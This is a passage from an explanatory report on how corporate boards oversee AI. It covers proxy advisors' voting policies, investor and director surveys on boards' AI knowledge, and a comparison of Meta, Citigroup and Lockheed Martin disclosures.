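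Technical knowledge also goes out of date quickly. A director who studied image recognition in 2019 would have learned little about agents that carry out purchases, but the question of who can stop a system applies to both. The Blue Ribbon Commission similarly says that experience with any one technology does not amount to proficiency. Many of the hardest decisions are also about values, which technical knowledge can't settle. For example, a bank has to decide how many wrongly refused loans it should accept in return for faster service.

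The objection is that questions are of little use to directors who can't judge the answers. Cheemin Bo-Linn, a director quoted by Corporate Board Member, says boards are very aware of the stakes but far behind on the basics. A board in that position can ask every question in the IoD's paper and learn almost nothing from the answers.

One of those questions is whether people affected by an AI decision can understand how the company made it. If a company uses a language model to screen job applications, the head of recruitment might answer yes because the system writes a reason for every rejection. A director who knows nothing about AI will probably be satisfied. A director who has read AICD's guide will be suspicious, because the guide warns that it is often impossible to explain how a model arrived at a particular output. A fluent director would also ask whether anyone has tested the reasons,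 for example by taking an application rejected for lack of experience, adding five years of experience, and resubmitting it. If the system still rejects it, the stated reason was probably not the real one.

The example suggests that the objection holds for lists of questions but is weaker against a guide that also teaches. The director needed fairly little knowledge to doubt a bad answer, but more to know what to ask next.

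The comparison with a balance sheet has a similar weakness. Directors who are not accountants can read one because accounting standards fix what the figures mean and an independent auditor has checked them. AI has much less of this support. EqualAI points out that companies lack the clear benchmarks that exist in other areas of regulation. The meaning of a figure such as "97% accurate" depends on how the person who designed the test chose to define it.

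Questions may also give false comfort. Courts look for evidence that a board discussed critical risks, and minutes that record questions and answers provide it. Directors may therefore protect themselves legally by asking, even if they can't judge the answers. That may be a reasonable liability rule, but it gives directors little reason to learn more.

The associations' reply is that directors need not judge the answers alone. They can use outside advisers, education and committees.

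Advisers are probably the best of these remedies, though a director who can't judge management's answer may not be able to judge the adviser's either. Still, it is easier to notice that two experts disagree than to find the flaw in what one of them says, so a second opinion helps even a board with little knowledge. The adviser has to be independent of management. Sandlin and colleagues warn of "circular governance", in which the people being overseen set the terms of the oversight, and this could easily happen if management chose and briefed the adviser. AICD suggests that larger boards hire an expert from time to time, but cautions against relying too much on outsiders.

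Education deals with the objection most directly, because it improves the director's own judgement. But none of the three associations offers evidence that directors who take a course oversee AI better. The associations also have an interest in recommending education, since they sell it. NACD's *Emerging Technology* page promotes a master class for directors, and AICD runs an "AI Fluency for Directors Sprint" with the University of Sydney and Deloitte. That interest is a reason to want better evidence than directors' satisfaction with the courses, though it doesn't make the courses bad.

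Committees let a few directors study AI more closely than the whole board could. On one commissioner's board, the other directors routinely chose to sit in on the technology committee's meetings, which spreads the knowledge. Without this, a board can come to depend on a committee as it would on a single expert. The IoD's review committee is different because its members are mostly company staff. They may know the systems well, but they could find it hard to veto a project that the chief executive wants. The IoD does make the committee accountable to the board, which would help if directors heard from the committee without executives in the room.

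All these remedies work better for some companies than for others. A retailer with a customer chatbot can hire a firm to test it and withdraw it if the results are bad. Getting a second opinion on a new frontier model is harder, because few people outside the developers have studied such systems closely. The associations wrote for companies like the retailer and say little about catastrophic harm.

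None of the three guides gives directors much practice in judging answers. NACD's simulated lawsuit comes closest, since directors had to act on what they heard. A board could run a simpler exercise by asking an outside expert to write two replies to the same question about one of the company's systems, one sound and one evasive, and seeing how many directors can tell which is which.

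## What do proxy advisors and investors expect of directors?

Director associations can only advise, but shareholders elect directors and can vote against them. A large investor may own shares in thousands of companies, too many to study one by one, so many investors pay a proxy advisor to recommend how to vote. The two biggest proxy advisors are Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis.

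Glass Lewis and ISS do not have policies that call for votes against directors because their boards lack AI literacy, despite common claims that they do. Glass Lewis asks companies to disclose how their boards oversee AI, but it generally won't oppose a director over AI unless an incident has already hurt shareholders. ISS asked investors about AI expertise in 2025, but AI was not among the main changes to its voting policy for 2026.

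### How a proxy advisor can press a board

A proxy advisor publishes a voting policy, which sets out when it will support or oppose directors, pay plans and shareholders' proposals. Before a company's annual meeting, the advisor's analysts apply the policy to the company and send clients a recommendation on each vote. Clients can follow the recommendation, ignore it, or have the advisor apply their own policy.

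Glass Lewis covers more than 30,000 meetings a year for clients who together manage over $40 trillion, according to its *2026 Benchmark Policy Guidelines*. It bases its recommendations only on public information, so a director's knowledge of AI can affect a recommendation only if the company or someone else has published something about it.

Directors rarely lose elections. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2026 Proxy Season Global Trends* (2026) reports that 63 nominees at US companies failed to win majority support in the 2026 season, compared with 72 in 2025. But a recommendation against a director can matter even when the director wins easily, because boards have a reason to respond to opposition well below half. If a director loses and the board keeps that person without fixing the problem, Glass Lewis may recommend voting against the chair of the nominating committee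 the following year. In rare cases, it considers doing so when only 20% of votes went against a director.

Proxy advisors can also score companies. ISS's QualityScore rates a company's governance against that of other companies. A score like this can take account of directors' AI skills without affecting ISS's voting recommendations, which follow its voting policy. A board with no AI expertise could get a worse score and still have ISS's support for every director. Any pressure to add AI expertise would have to come from investors who read the score, or from directors who dislike ranking below a competitor.

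### What Glass Lewis asks for

Glass Lewis introduced its policy on board oversight of AI for 2025 and kept it in the 2026 guidelines. It suggests that boards "may seek to" fill gaps in directors' knowledge by "engaging in continued board education and/or appointing directors with AI expertise", but does not require either.

Glass Lewis is firmer about disclosure. It says every company that develops or uses AI should explain the board's role in overseeing it, including how the company is "ensuring directors are fully versed on this rapidly evolving and dynamic issue". "Fully versed" sounds like a much higher standard than the AICD's "minimum viable understanding", but Glass Lewis doesn't define it or test for it. It also lets each company decide whether the full board, a committee or particular directors oversee AI.

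Glass Lewis then limits what happens to companies that fall short. Without a material incident involving AI, it "will generally not make voting recommendations" based on a company's oversight or disclosure. A recommendation against a director would normally come only after these steps:

1. Evidence emerges that poor oversight or management of AI has caused material harm to shareholders.
2. Glass Lewis reviews the company's governance and identifies the directors or committees responsible for AI risks.
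3. It examines how the board responded to the problem and what the company disclosed.
4. If it finds the oversight, response or disclosure insufficient, it may recommend voting against the appropriate directors.

*Glass Lewis Policies Affecting Director Elections* (2026), a summary for companies by the law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges, lists the circumstances in which directors risk a negative recommendation. It likewise includes AI only where an incident has caused material harm to shareholders.

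Glass Lewis is stricter on some other subjects. If a company in the Russell 1000, an index of the largest US companies, doesn't explicitly disclose the board's role in overseeing environmental and social issues, Glass Lewis will generally recommend against the chair of the governance committee, even if nothing has gone wrong. Weil notes that it may also oppose members of an audit committee that lacks proper financial expertise. Glass Lewis chose instead to treat AI like cybersecurity, generally waiting for serious harm before it opposes directors.

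Glass Lewis may also recommend voting against the chair of the nominating committee if a lack of directors with relevant experience has contributed to a company's poor performance. That experience could include AI, but the rule again applies only after the company has performed poorly, and it would be hard to show that a lack of AI knowledge contributed.

Suppose the car insurer that uses a model to set prices has no directors with training in AI and doesn't mention the subject in its proxy statement. Glass Lewis would generally do nothing. If the model then undercharged thousands of high-risk drivers and wiped out most of a year's profit, Glass Lewis would find out which committee was responsible and might oppose its members. But if the model overcharged one ethnic group for years, the harm would fall on customers, and the directors would have little to fear from Glass Lewis's policy until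 fines, lawsuits or lost business also hurt shareholders.

As with Delaware's duty of oversight, this limit matters most at a frontier developer, where harm to shareholders is the wrong signal to wait for and would probably come too late.

### What ISS has asked, and what it has done

ISS surveys investors and companies each year before it revises its voting policy. The summer 2025 survey included several questions on AI, and Chen and Cicalese (2025) published the results in *2025 ISS Global Benchmark Policy Survey*. ISS received 248 responses, 165 from investors and 83 from others, mainly companies and their advisers. Anyone interested could take part, so the respondents aren't a representative sample. Only four identified themselves as directors of listed companies.

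The most relevant question was whether every board needs AI expertise or a dedicated committee:

| Answer | Investors (154) | Others (55) |
|---|---|---|
| Most boards should have some AI expertise among their members | 21% | 16% |
| Only companies where AI is central or poses significant risks need an expert or a dedicated committee | 40% | 25% |
| Unless AI is central or poses significant risks, access to outside advisers is enough for most boards | 38% | 58% |

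The last two answers express almost the same opinion. Together they show that 79% of the investors did not think most boards need an AI expert, although many would expect one, or a dedicated committee, at a company built around AI. That expectation applies much more to a frontier developer than to a retailer.

Only 19% of the investors considered a board's public disclosure of its AI oversight a strong sign that the board understands AI. Another 69% said that disclosure alone doesn't necessarily imply a solid understanding, and 12% saw little correlation between the two.

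Investors still wanted information about directors' skills. ISS asked what might show that a board is equipped to oversee AI, and let respondents choose several answers. The 153 investors made 493 selections, so most of them chose most of the answers. Converted into shares of investors, about 88% chose disclosure of directors' AI expertise or experience, and about 76% chose disclosure of training. Among companies and other non-investors, 50% chose expertise. Chen and Cicalese conclude that respondents had no clear preference, because each of the four main answers received roughly a quarter of all selections, but that measure understates how many investors chose each answer. Most investors would treat expertise as useful evidence about a board, even though few think that most boards must have it.

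None of this became a voting rule for 2026. *ISS Publishes 2026 Benchmark Policy Changes* (Bell, Ben-Tzur and Gartland, 2026) lists the main changes as covering unequal voting rights, executive pay, share-based pay plans, and shareholder proposals on environmental and social topics, but not AI. ISS could still return to the subject, since its *Benchmark Policy Changes For Comment 2026* (2025) noted that some questions in the survey might inform its policies in later years.

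There was little sign of that a year later. *ISS Launches Annual Global Benchmark Policy Survey* (Ervine, 2026) lists ten topics in the 2026 survey for the US market, including directors' tenure, bonuses and nature-related risks, but none is about AI. The survey is an imperfect guide to the 2027 policy, which takes effect in February. Okapi Partners (2026), which advises companies on shareholder votes, notes that ISS often asks about issues without changing its policy afterwards. Still, if ISS were planning to judge directors on their knowledge of AI, it would probably have asked about it again.

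### How many investors want disclosure?

Glass Lewis has surveyed investors too. Wenger, in *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses*, reports these results for US investors:

- In 2024, 65% said all companies should clearly disclose how the board oversees AI governance and ethics.
- In 2024, 46% said that the full board, an existing committee or a separate committee should have the task of overseeing AI.
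- In 2024, 49% said companies should write this responsibility into a committee charter or similar document.
- In 2025, 67% said they considered AI issues case by case, while 29% had no benchmarks or voting policies for them.

Wenger, Glass Lewis's lead analyst of policy and content, doesn't report how many investors answered. Wenger concludes that most investors favour formal oversight structures, but both figures on structure are below half. The 46% figure is especially hard to interpret because the answer those investors chose covers nearly every way a board could oversee AI, and Wenger doesn't report what the other 54% preferred.

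The 65% looks stronger, but it depends on the question's wording. When ISS asked a similar question in 2025, respondents could choose disclosure only at companies where AI plays a significant role. Of the investors, 54% chose that option and 43% wanted disclosure from all or most companies. The two firms surveyed different investors in different years, so the results aren't directly comparable, but many of the investors who want "all companies" to disclose would probably accept an exception for companies that hardly use AI. Companies were much less keen on broad disclosure, and only 13% of the non-investors in ISS's survey wanted it in all or most cases.

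Investors can also ask for information directly by putting a proposal to a vote at the annual meeting. Wenger counts only nine proposals about companies' use of AI in 2025, the same number as in 2024, even though interest in the technology was growing quickly.

Regulators could make disclosure compulsory. In December 2025 the Investor Advisory Committee of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) recommended that companies define what they mean by "artificial intelligence", disclose how their boards oversee its deployment, and report its material effects on internal operations and consumers. The SEC does not have to act on these recommendations. As Wenger summarises them, they are about how the board organises its oversight and would not require companies to disclose what any director knows.

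Similarly, the SEC's 2023 cybersecurity rules require companies to describe how the board oversees cyber risks and what expertise management has in handling them, but Glass Lewis mentions no such requirement for directors' expertise. If the SEC followed its committee's advice on AI, shareholders could more easily learn which board committee is responsible, but they would still have to rely on voluntary disclosure to learn whether its members understand AI.

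### Meta, Citigroup and Lockheed Martin

Wenger shows what a disclosure test looks like in practice by comparing three large companies' filings from 2025. The test has six items: whether the board oversees AI and in what form, whether the company discloses directors' AI skills, whether directors receive education on AI, whether there is an AI policy, whether the company discusses AI risks, and whether shareholders put forward proposals about AI. The items on directors and the board came out as follows:

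| | Meta | Citigroup | Lockheed Martin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who oversees AI | Privacy and Product Compliance Committee | Technology Committee | Full board, with some tasks assigned to three committees |
| Directors' AI skills | No disclosure of director skills | No directors identified as having AI expertise | Directors with AI expertise identified in the skills matrix |
| Education for directors | Not disclosed | A programme that includes AI | Disclosed |

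Meta trains frontier models and builds AI into products that billions of people use. It told shareholders which committee was responsible for AI, and discussed AI risks and a copyright dispute over its training data in its annual report. But it disclosed less about its directors' knowledge of AI than the bank or the weapons manufacturer did.

Citigroup named no AI experts but described training for its directors. It also explained that criminals could use AI to steal identities and get past its security checks, a risk specific to its industry. Lockheed did best. Besides the skills matrix, it set out its AI ethics policy and explained what each committee does, including one that regularly looks at AI in the company's classified programmes.

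Still, a shareholder who used the test to compare these filings would have good reason to ask Meta why it said nothing about its directors' skills. The test also identifies the committee to question, which would help Glass Lewis if it ever had to decide whom to hold responsible after an incident.

The test can't show which board understands AI best. Meta's directors may know a great deal that the company chose not to publish. A tick in Lockheed's matrix could mean years of building AI systems or time spent running a department that bought some. The NACD's guide tells boards to verify such credentials, but an outsider with only the proxy statement can't check whether they did. Citigroup's programme could be a serious course or a short talk once a year.

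Wenger also suggests that Lockheed may have had no shareholder proposals about AI because its disclosure and meetings with investors had dealt with their concerns. That is possible, but a simpler explanation is that Lockheed is in a different business from Meta. The proposals at Meta were about matters such as the use of data and deepfakes in the sexual exploitation of children, which arise more naturally at a company that runs social networks than at one that sells fighter jets to governments. Three companies are too few to show whether good disclosure prevents proposals.

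The test also has the same six items for every company, so it takes little account of what a particular board might have to decide. Meta could fill in its skills matrix, describe a training course and pass the test without telling shareholders whether any director could judge if a frontier model was safe to release. The test wouldn't cover a privately held developer, which has no proxy statement to examine.

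Even if a proxy advisor opposed Meta's directors, it would have little power over them, because Meta has two classes of shares and the class with extra votes gives its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, control of director elections. Several of the AI proposals in 2025 won high support from unaffiliated shareholders, but the overall results did not show this.

### Proxy advisors are losing influence

The pressure on boards was already mild, and the firms behind it have become more cautious. In October 2025, after Republican criticism of its positions on diversity and the environment, Glass Lewis announced that it would replace its single set of voting recommendations with several perspectives for clients to choose from, according to The Irish Times' *Glass Lewis to end benchmark voting recommendations on proxy issues* (2025).

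Cooley's *Glass Lewis Moving (Gradually) to Bespoke Policies Rather Than Benchmark* reported that ISS had no plans to drop its own standard policy but had launched research services without voting recommendations. For 2026, ISS also began to judge case by case several common types of environmental and social proposal that it had previously supported by default. Cooley's *ISS Governance Announces US 2026 Benchmark Policy Updates* (2025) suggests that both political pressure and changing investor opinion may explain this.

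A December 2025 executive order added to the pressure on proxy advisors by directing federal agencies to increase their oversight of them and curb their influence on shareholder voting, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *Glass Lewis Publishes 2026 Benchmark Proxy Voting Policy Guidelines*. The scrutiny continued into late 2026, when *ISS 2027 Benchmark Policy Updates and the SEC Voting Data Order* (Duman, 2026) reported a court order about data on how ISS's clients vote.

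These events make a strict new rule on directors' AI knowledge less likely. Such a rule would tell companies what kind of people to put on their boards, which has been especially contentious for proxy advisors. In February 2025 ISS stopped considering gender, race and ethnicity when making recommendations on directors of US companies. AI expertise is less divisive than diversity, but a proxy advisor under investigation or threat of regulation has little reason to start a new argument about who belongs on a board.

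Glass Lewis's existing AI policy will probably stay in place for the 2027 season. *Glass Lewis Provides Update on Advisory Approach* (Lynn, 2026) reports that the firm will keep its benchmark guidelines that season, with limited changes to reflect major developments in regulation and governance. The firm plans to introduce the new perspectives in September 2027, after most US companies have held their annual meetings, so boards would see the main effect in 2028.

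The change may also be smaller than it sounds, because most of Glass Lewis's clients already use their own policies or a specialised one, according to Cooley. But the benchmark gives companies a single public text to prepare for. Fox, Gerber and Gonzalez-Sussman warn in *Glass Lewis To End Benchmark Proxy Voting Policy* that votes may become harder to predict without it. A nominating committee wanting to know whether shareholders expect an AI expert on the board would have to ask its largest investors one at a time.

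Glass Lewis now proposes four perspectives, and the choice between them could matter for AI. Under "Business Fundamentals", it would be flexible about governance standards at companies whose boards and managers have a strong record of returns. An AI company with a fast-rising share price might therefore get lenient treatment even if its directors knew little about AI. "Foundational Governance" would treat core standards as essential, and "Global Stewardship" would add close scrutiny of sustainability risks that are financially material to the company.

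The fourth, "Sustainability Focused", would also cover risks that could become material over longer periods or across an investor's whole portfolio. This perspective is the most relevant to frontier AI. A pension fund that owns shares in thousands of companies would lose money if one developer caused a disaster that damaged the rest, so it has a financial reason to care about harm outside the developer. Glass Lewis has not said that it will apply the perspective to AI in this way, and the investors who choose it may be a minority.

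## How much do directors say they know about AI?

Proxy advisors judge directors by what companies publish about them. Accounting firms, consultancies and director associations instead ask directors, or the executives who work with them, how much the board knows. Respondents usually say it knows little, but the share who rate their board's knowledge of AI as low ranges from a quarter to almost four-fifths, depending on the survey. None of the surveys tested directors' knowledge, so all of these figures are opinions.

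### Deloitte: from 79% to 66%

The accounting and consulting firm Deloitte (2024) surveyed 468 board members and senior executives in 57 countries between May and July 2024. Of these, 79% said their boards had limited, minimal or no knowledge or experience of AI, and 2% called their boards highly knowledgeable and experienced. Deloitte published the results of a repeat survey in *Governance of AI*. It surveyed 695 people in 56 countries in January and February 2025, and 66% reported limited to no knowledge or experience.

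Board members made up 84% of the 2025 sample and executives the other 16%. Of the respondents, 42% served at listed companies, 42% at private companies (including family businesses), and the rest at state-owned organisations and nonprofits. More than half (54%) came from organisations with annual revenue under $1 billion, and only 8% worked in technology. The 66% is therefore an average across a mixed group and may not hold for large listed companies.

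Deloitte presents the 13-point fall as an improvement. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the fall, because the margin of error on the difference would be about five points either way if both samples were random. But neither sample was random, and the two groups of respondents may have differed in ways that affect the answer.

A change in the mix of company sizes could have this effect. Suppose that in both years 80% of respondents from organisations with revenue under $1 billion said their boards knew little, and 50% of those from larger ones did. With the 2025 mix of sizes, the overall figure would be 66%. If smaller organisations had made up 70% of the 2024 sample, that year's figure would have been 71%. About 5 of the 13 points would then have come from surveying a larger share of respondents from large companies, even if boards' knowledge hadn't changed. Deloitte's reports don't break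 down the 2024 sample by size, so people outside the firm can't check this. But size could hardly explain the whole change, because in this example 97% of the 2024 sample would have had to come from smaller organisations.

The phrase "knowledge or experience" also makes the change hard to interpret. A director who has spent six months drafting emails with ChatGPT could truthfully report more experience with AI without being any better at judging management's AI plans.

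Other answers in the two surveys moved in the same direction. The share of respondents who said AI was not on the board's agenda fell from 45% to 31%, and the share unhappy with how much time the board spent on it fell from 46% to 33%. People can report these things more accurately than their own knowledge, so the answers make it more likely that there was some real improvement. They aren't independent evidence, though, because they come from the same two groups of people.

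### One survey, three names

Some sources credit the 66% figure to other firms. Axios' *AI gaps in the boardroom are becoming a reputational risk* credits it to McKinsey, and the CLS Blue Sky Blog article by Maciejko and his co-authors credits "two-thirds" to EY. A reader who saw all three versions might think three consulting firms had reached the same result independently.

The figures showing that about two-thirds of directors say their boards know too little about AI almost certainly all come from Deloitte. Axios reports that 66% of directors say their boards have "limited to no knowledge or experience" with AI, and that nearly one in three say it isn't on their agendas. Deloitte's report contains the same phrase, the same 66%, and a figure of 31% for AI not being on the agenda. The CLS Blue Sky Blog article says that two-thirds of directors say their boards "don't know enough about AI",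 which matches Deloitte's caption beside the 66% word for word. McKinsey or EY may have quoted Deloitte, and later writers may then have credited the wrong firm.

Both articles also attribute the figure to directors, although about one respondent in six was an executive. Deloitte's own caption goes further than the answers support. Respondents described how much their boards knew, and "limited" knowledge may be enough for a chain of garden centres that uses AI only to forecast demand. Elsewhere, Deloitte writes that two-thirds of the people surveyed reported limited to no AI knowledge, although they were describing their boards, not themselves.

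### PwC: directors want more AI skills but recruit for fit

PwC, another accounting and consulting firm, surveys directors of US public companies every year. About 600 took part in its *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026), published in September. Directors could choose up to three skills that their board as a whole needed to strengthen to improve its oversight, and 71% chose AI. That was more than twice the share for any other skill, according to PwC's online summary, *Governing what’s next* (2026).

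PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation* (2026), a guide for directors, overstates this result when it reports that 71% call AI the capability "most in need of strengthening". Directors could choose more than one capability, and one who chose AI, cybersecurity and finance may have thought finance the most urgent. The 71% also doesn't measure how little boards know, because the technology changes so fast that a board that had already studied AI closely might still choose it.

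The same survey suggests that directors don't look for this knowledge when they recruit. Only 27% rated specialised expertise as very important in their next board candidate, while 81% gave that rating to alignment with the board's culture and ways of working. Directors rated each criterion separately, so they could rate both as very important.

PwC calls this a disconnect, but there are innocent explanations. The survey listed "specialized expertise" as a single item, with cybersecurity, AI and sustainability as examples, so a director who wanted an AI expert but not a sustainability expert had no good way to say so. Boards may also plan to train the directors they have, as the director associations recommend. Still, only 36% of the directors who wanted a colleague replaced said their board factored skill gaps into succession planning, which suggests many boards don't act on the gaps they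 identify.

Another possible explanation is that directors distinguish between experts and colleagues with a basic understanding of AI. Boston Consulting Group's *CEOs and Boards Are Aligned on AI in Theory, but Divided* (2026) reports that 80% of board members surveyed thought every prospective director, including those chosen for other skills, should have to demonstrate an understanding of how AI could reshape the company's industry. The two results are compatible if directors want a basic understanding from everyone and expertise from only a few. Most investors in ISS's 2025 survey took a similar view.

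Directors may lack good information as well as knowledge of AI. In PwC's survey, 82% of directors saw room to improve the materials their boards receive. *Boards put AI investments at risk due to lack of knowledge* (Hodge, 2026), an article on PwC's findings, reports that directors don't understand how AI works or creates value, and that boards don't think highly of the information behind their companies' AI strategies. A course would help directors understand AI, but it wouldn't improve the information they receive.

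*BDO 2026 Board Survey* (Jaeger, 2026) reports on a survey that the accounting firm BDO published in November 2026, in which directors expected keeping pace with AI and other emerging technologies to be their boards' biggest challenge. A year earlier, BDO polled more than 200 public company directors for *From Adoption to Integration* (2025), and 32% said that advancing the use of emerging technology would take up the most board time.

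The insurance broker Willis surveyed directors and officers about risk instead. In *Geopolitical and AI related risks among top concerns for directors and officers* (2026), 56% of respondents rated AI as a very or extremely important risk to their organisation, rising to 71% in North America. These answers show that AI worries boards, but not how well they understand it. A director who has just learned how easily criminals can clone a chief executive's voice may worry more than one who has never heard of voice cloning.

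### How boards are learning

NACD asks boards what they do about AI, which is easier to answer accurately than how much they know. Its *2025 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* found that more than 62% of directors said they now set aside agenda time for the full board to discuss AI. NACD reserves most of the results for its members, so other figures come from secondary sources, and some of them seem to conflict.

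Axios cites an NACD figure that 6% of boards have a dedicated committee to oversee AI, while the CLS Blue Sky Blog cites another NACD figure, that 27% have added AI governance to their committee charters. Both can be true because a board can add AI to its audit committee's charter without creating a new committee.

The figures on how often boards discuss AI are also compatible. Deloitte found AI on the agenda at least once a year for 69% of respondents, close to NACD's 62%, but at every meeting for only 17%. Protiviti's *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting* gives a higher figure for every meeting, from a survey of 772 board members and executives in late 2025. How attentive boards seem depends largely on whether the question is about every meeting or any meeting.

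The results on education differ more. Axios, citing NACD, reports that 17% of boards have an AI education plan for directors, while 48% of Deloitte's respondents said their boards were receiving foundational education in AI. Much of the gap is probably because a board can provide some education, such as an hour-long talk on chatbots by the chief technology officer, without having a plan.

*AI Governance* (Morrison, 2026) summarises how boards were building their knowledge of AI, based on a 2026 survey by The Conference Board, a US business membership organisation and think tank. The most common method was discussion in ordinary board or committee meetings (67%), followed by briefings from management or experts (49%) and the use of external advisers (42%). Fewer boards used formal education or recruited AI experts.

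This is inexpensive and ties the lessons to the company's own decisions. But much of the teaching will come from managers, which risks the "circular governance" that Sandlin and colleagues warn about. In Deloitte's survey, 59% said board members were also studying AI independently, which would help if they chose good sources.

### What executives think of their boards

The Conference Board (2026) surveyed 130 executives, mostly at US public companies. Of these, 23% (about 30 people) considered their board highly fluent in AI, 51% moderately fluent, and 25% barely fluent or not at all. Morrison adds that the executives worked in governance, sustainability and corporate citizenship. The CLS Blue Sky Blog article wrongly describes the 23% as directors rating themselves. The figure does not measure how confident directors are in their own knowledge.

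The label also varies, with the Conference Board calling these boards highly "fluent" and Morrison calling them highly "AI literate". Fluency is the higher standard, but an executive might reasonably call the board fluent after seeing directors follow a presentation, without ever having seen them catch a mistake.

One advantage of asking executives about directors' knowledge of AI is that they aren't grading themselves. They also hear the board's questions and may know when one misses the point. But some executives rarely see the board at work. *How boards are using AI today* (Cooper and Morrison, 2026) reports that most respondents to a Deloitte survey were unsure whether their directors used advanced technology tools at all. Those respondents are poorly placed to judge how well their directors understand the tools.

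Executives' ratings of a board can depend heavily on how close they are to it. For PwC's *Board effectiveness* (2026), PwC and The Conference Board surveyed more than 500 senior executives about their boards' overall effectiveness. Among executives who were themselves board members, 95% rated the board excellent or good, compared with 26% of those who attended some board meetings and 17% of those who rarely dealt with the board. PwC suggests that people closer to the board have a more nuanced view of it, but the executives with seats on the board were also rating themselves. If ratings of AI fluency follow the same pattern, The Conference Board's 23% could have been much higher or lower with a different mix of executives.

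In March 2026, BCG surveyed 274 board members and 351 chief executives. Their companies all had annual revenue of at least $100 million, and about three-quarters were private. Of the board members, 75% said their understanding of AI was at least as good as their peers'. But nearly 40% of the chief executives said their boards lacked an informed view of how AI was reshaping growth strategy, and more than half wanted directors to better understand the gap between hype and reality.

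Those results are consistent with each other and with Deloitte's 66%, because directors can all be level with their peers if none of them knows much. Some of the chief executives' criticism may also reflect irritation, since about 60% felt their boards were rushing the company into AI. A director who asks why a competitor is moving faster may be badly informed, or may have asked a question the chief executive finds hard to answer.

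BCG also suggests that directors who know less about AI are more impatient to adopt it, but the evidence looks very thin. Its chart shows how board members who were "uncertain of their AI knowledge" felt about the pace of adoption, and their answers split 40%, 20% and 40%. Only about 2% of the board members, five or six people, seem to have rated themselves "uncertain". If they are the group in the chart, the percentages probably represent two, one and two directors.

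### The main surveys side by side

Quotation marks in the table show a sponsor's own wording. The other questions are paraphrases.

| Survey | Date | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | May–July 2024 | 468 people in 57 countries (86% board members, 14% executives) | How much knowledge or experience of AI the board has | 79% limited, minimal or none; 2% high |
| Deloitte | January–February 2025 | 695 people in 56 countries (84% board members, 16% executives) | How much knowledge or experience of AI the board has | 66% limited to none |
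| NACD | Published July 2025 | Directors and others who serve public company boards | Whether the board sets aside agenda time for full-board discussions of AI | More than 62% of directors said yes |
| BCG | March 2026 | 274 board members at companies with revenue of $100 million or more | "How would you assess the level of AI understanding in your current board position?" | 75% level with or ahead of peers |
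| The Conference Board | Published April 2026 | 130 executives, mostly at US public companies | How fluent the board is in AI | 23% high; 51% moderate; 25% low or none |
| PwC | Published September 2026 | 594 directors of US public companies | "Which skills does your board as a whole need to strengthen" for better oversight (up to three) | 71% chose AI |
| PwC | Published September 2026 | 586–595 directors of US public companies | "how important is each of the following criteria" for the next board candidate | Very important: 27% specialised expertise; 81% cultural alignment |

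### Which way could the flaws push the results?

The different answer scales are probably the main reason Deloitte's 66% is so far from The Conference Board's 25%. Both figures describe boards at the bottom of a scale, and the gap is far too wide for a year of learning to explain. A board whose members have all taken a one-day course and can follow a briefing could fairly be described as having "limited" knowledge on Deloitte's scale and "moderate" fluency on The Conference Board's. It would then be counted in Deloitte's 66% but not in The Conference Board's 25%.

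Even a single survey can give opposite impressions, depending on which figure is reported. In The Conference Board's results, three-quarters of executives don't consider their board highly fluent in AI, but three-quarters consider it at least moderately fluent.

Wording has a similar effect on questions about behaviour. OnBoard's *2026 Board Effectiveness Survey* (2026), from a company that sells software to boards, reports that 92% of directors had used AI for board work in the previous six months. PwC found that 40% use it in their oversight role. OnBoard surveyed 531 governance professionals, who may be keener on technology than most directors. Its question also seems to cover a director who once asked a chatbot to summarise a long paper at home, but who might not count that as using AI for oversight when answering PwC. If surveys differ this much on whether directors use AI, they can't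 measure precisely how well directors understand it.

Self-assessment could bias the results in either direction. Directors who know little about AI may rate their boards too highly because they do not realise what they are missing. Directors who have studied it may be more aware of the gaps and choose "limited" out of modesty. A board's rating might even fall after its directors take a good course. If both errors occur, the average could still be roughly right, but the surveys would be a poor way to tell strong boards from weak ones.

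In most of these surveys, one person also rates a whole board. That person might be thinking of the board's best-informed member or of a typical one. Loyalty would tend to raise the rating, and almost half of the directors PwC surveyed said their boards' formal assessments weren't candid enough. Frustration with colleagues would lower it, and 55% of the same directors thought at least one person on their board should be replaced.

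A short test would avoid some of these problems. It could include questions such as whether to trust a language model's stated reason for rejecting a job application. A few such questions wouldn't show whether a director oversees AI well, but they would at least measure different boards by the same standard. Sponsors may hesitate because busy directors, many of them potential clients, might refuse to take an exam.

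Nobody knows how the people who answer these surveys differ from those who don't. Neither Deloitte nor BCG gives a response rate. NACD's *Boards prioritize strategic execution, technology and people heading into 2026* (2025) refers to an annual survey "of more than 24,000 NACD members", which is probably the number invited, not the number who replied. Directors interested in AI seem more likely to answer questions about it, which would make boards look better informed than they are. Deloitte's sample includes many smaller organisations, which may have the opposite effect if large companies can afford more training and better advisers.

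The sponsors also benefit commercially if boards feel unprepared, because Deloitte, PwC and BCG advise companies on AI, NACD sells courses, and Willis sells insurance for directors. There is no sign that they falsify answers, but the incentive can affect what they ask and emphasise. PwC's *Caribbean Corporate Governance Survey 2026* (2026) reports that "only 41%" of respondents in Bermuda strongly agreed that their board had the skills to oversee AI strategy, and treats this as a capability gap. But the 41% excludes respondents who merely agreed, and it is very high compared with the results of Deloitte's 2024 survey.

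### What survives

The best-supported finding is that few boards know a lot about AI. Only 2% of Deloitte's respondents called their boards highly knowledgeable in 2024, and 23% of The Conference Board's executives called theirs highly fluent in 2026. The scales, countries and respondents differed, but in both surveys a large majority did not give their boards the top rating. The finding could be badly wrong only if both directors and executives greatly underrated their boards, and it's hard to see why executives would. Most US directors also want their boards to know more about AI (71% in PwC's survey).

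It is also fairly clear that boards pay AI more attention than they did in mid-2024, because the evidence is respondents' answers about agendas, which they can remember. It is less certain that boards have learned much as a result.

The surveys can't support a claim as exact as "two-thirds of boards are ignorant about AI", because Deloitte counted people, not boards, and several respondents could have served on the same board. The surveys also don't show how many boards know too little for the decisions they face, which depends on the company. Knowledge that is ample for a chain of garden centres could be dangerously inadequate for a bank that uses AI to approve loans.

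The surveys provide almost no information about directors of frontier AI developers. About 56 of Deloitte's 695 respondents came from technology companies of any kind, and Deloitte doesn't report their answers separately. Even if it did, a director could be highly fluent by The Conference Board's standard and still be unable to judge from a new model's test results whether it was safe to release.

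## How many boards have a director with AI expertise, and does it make a difference?

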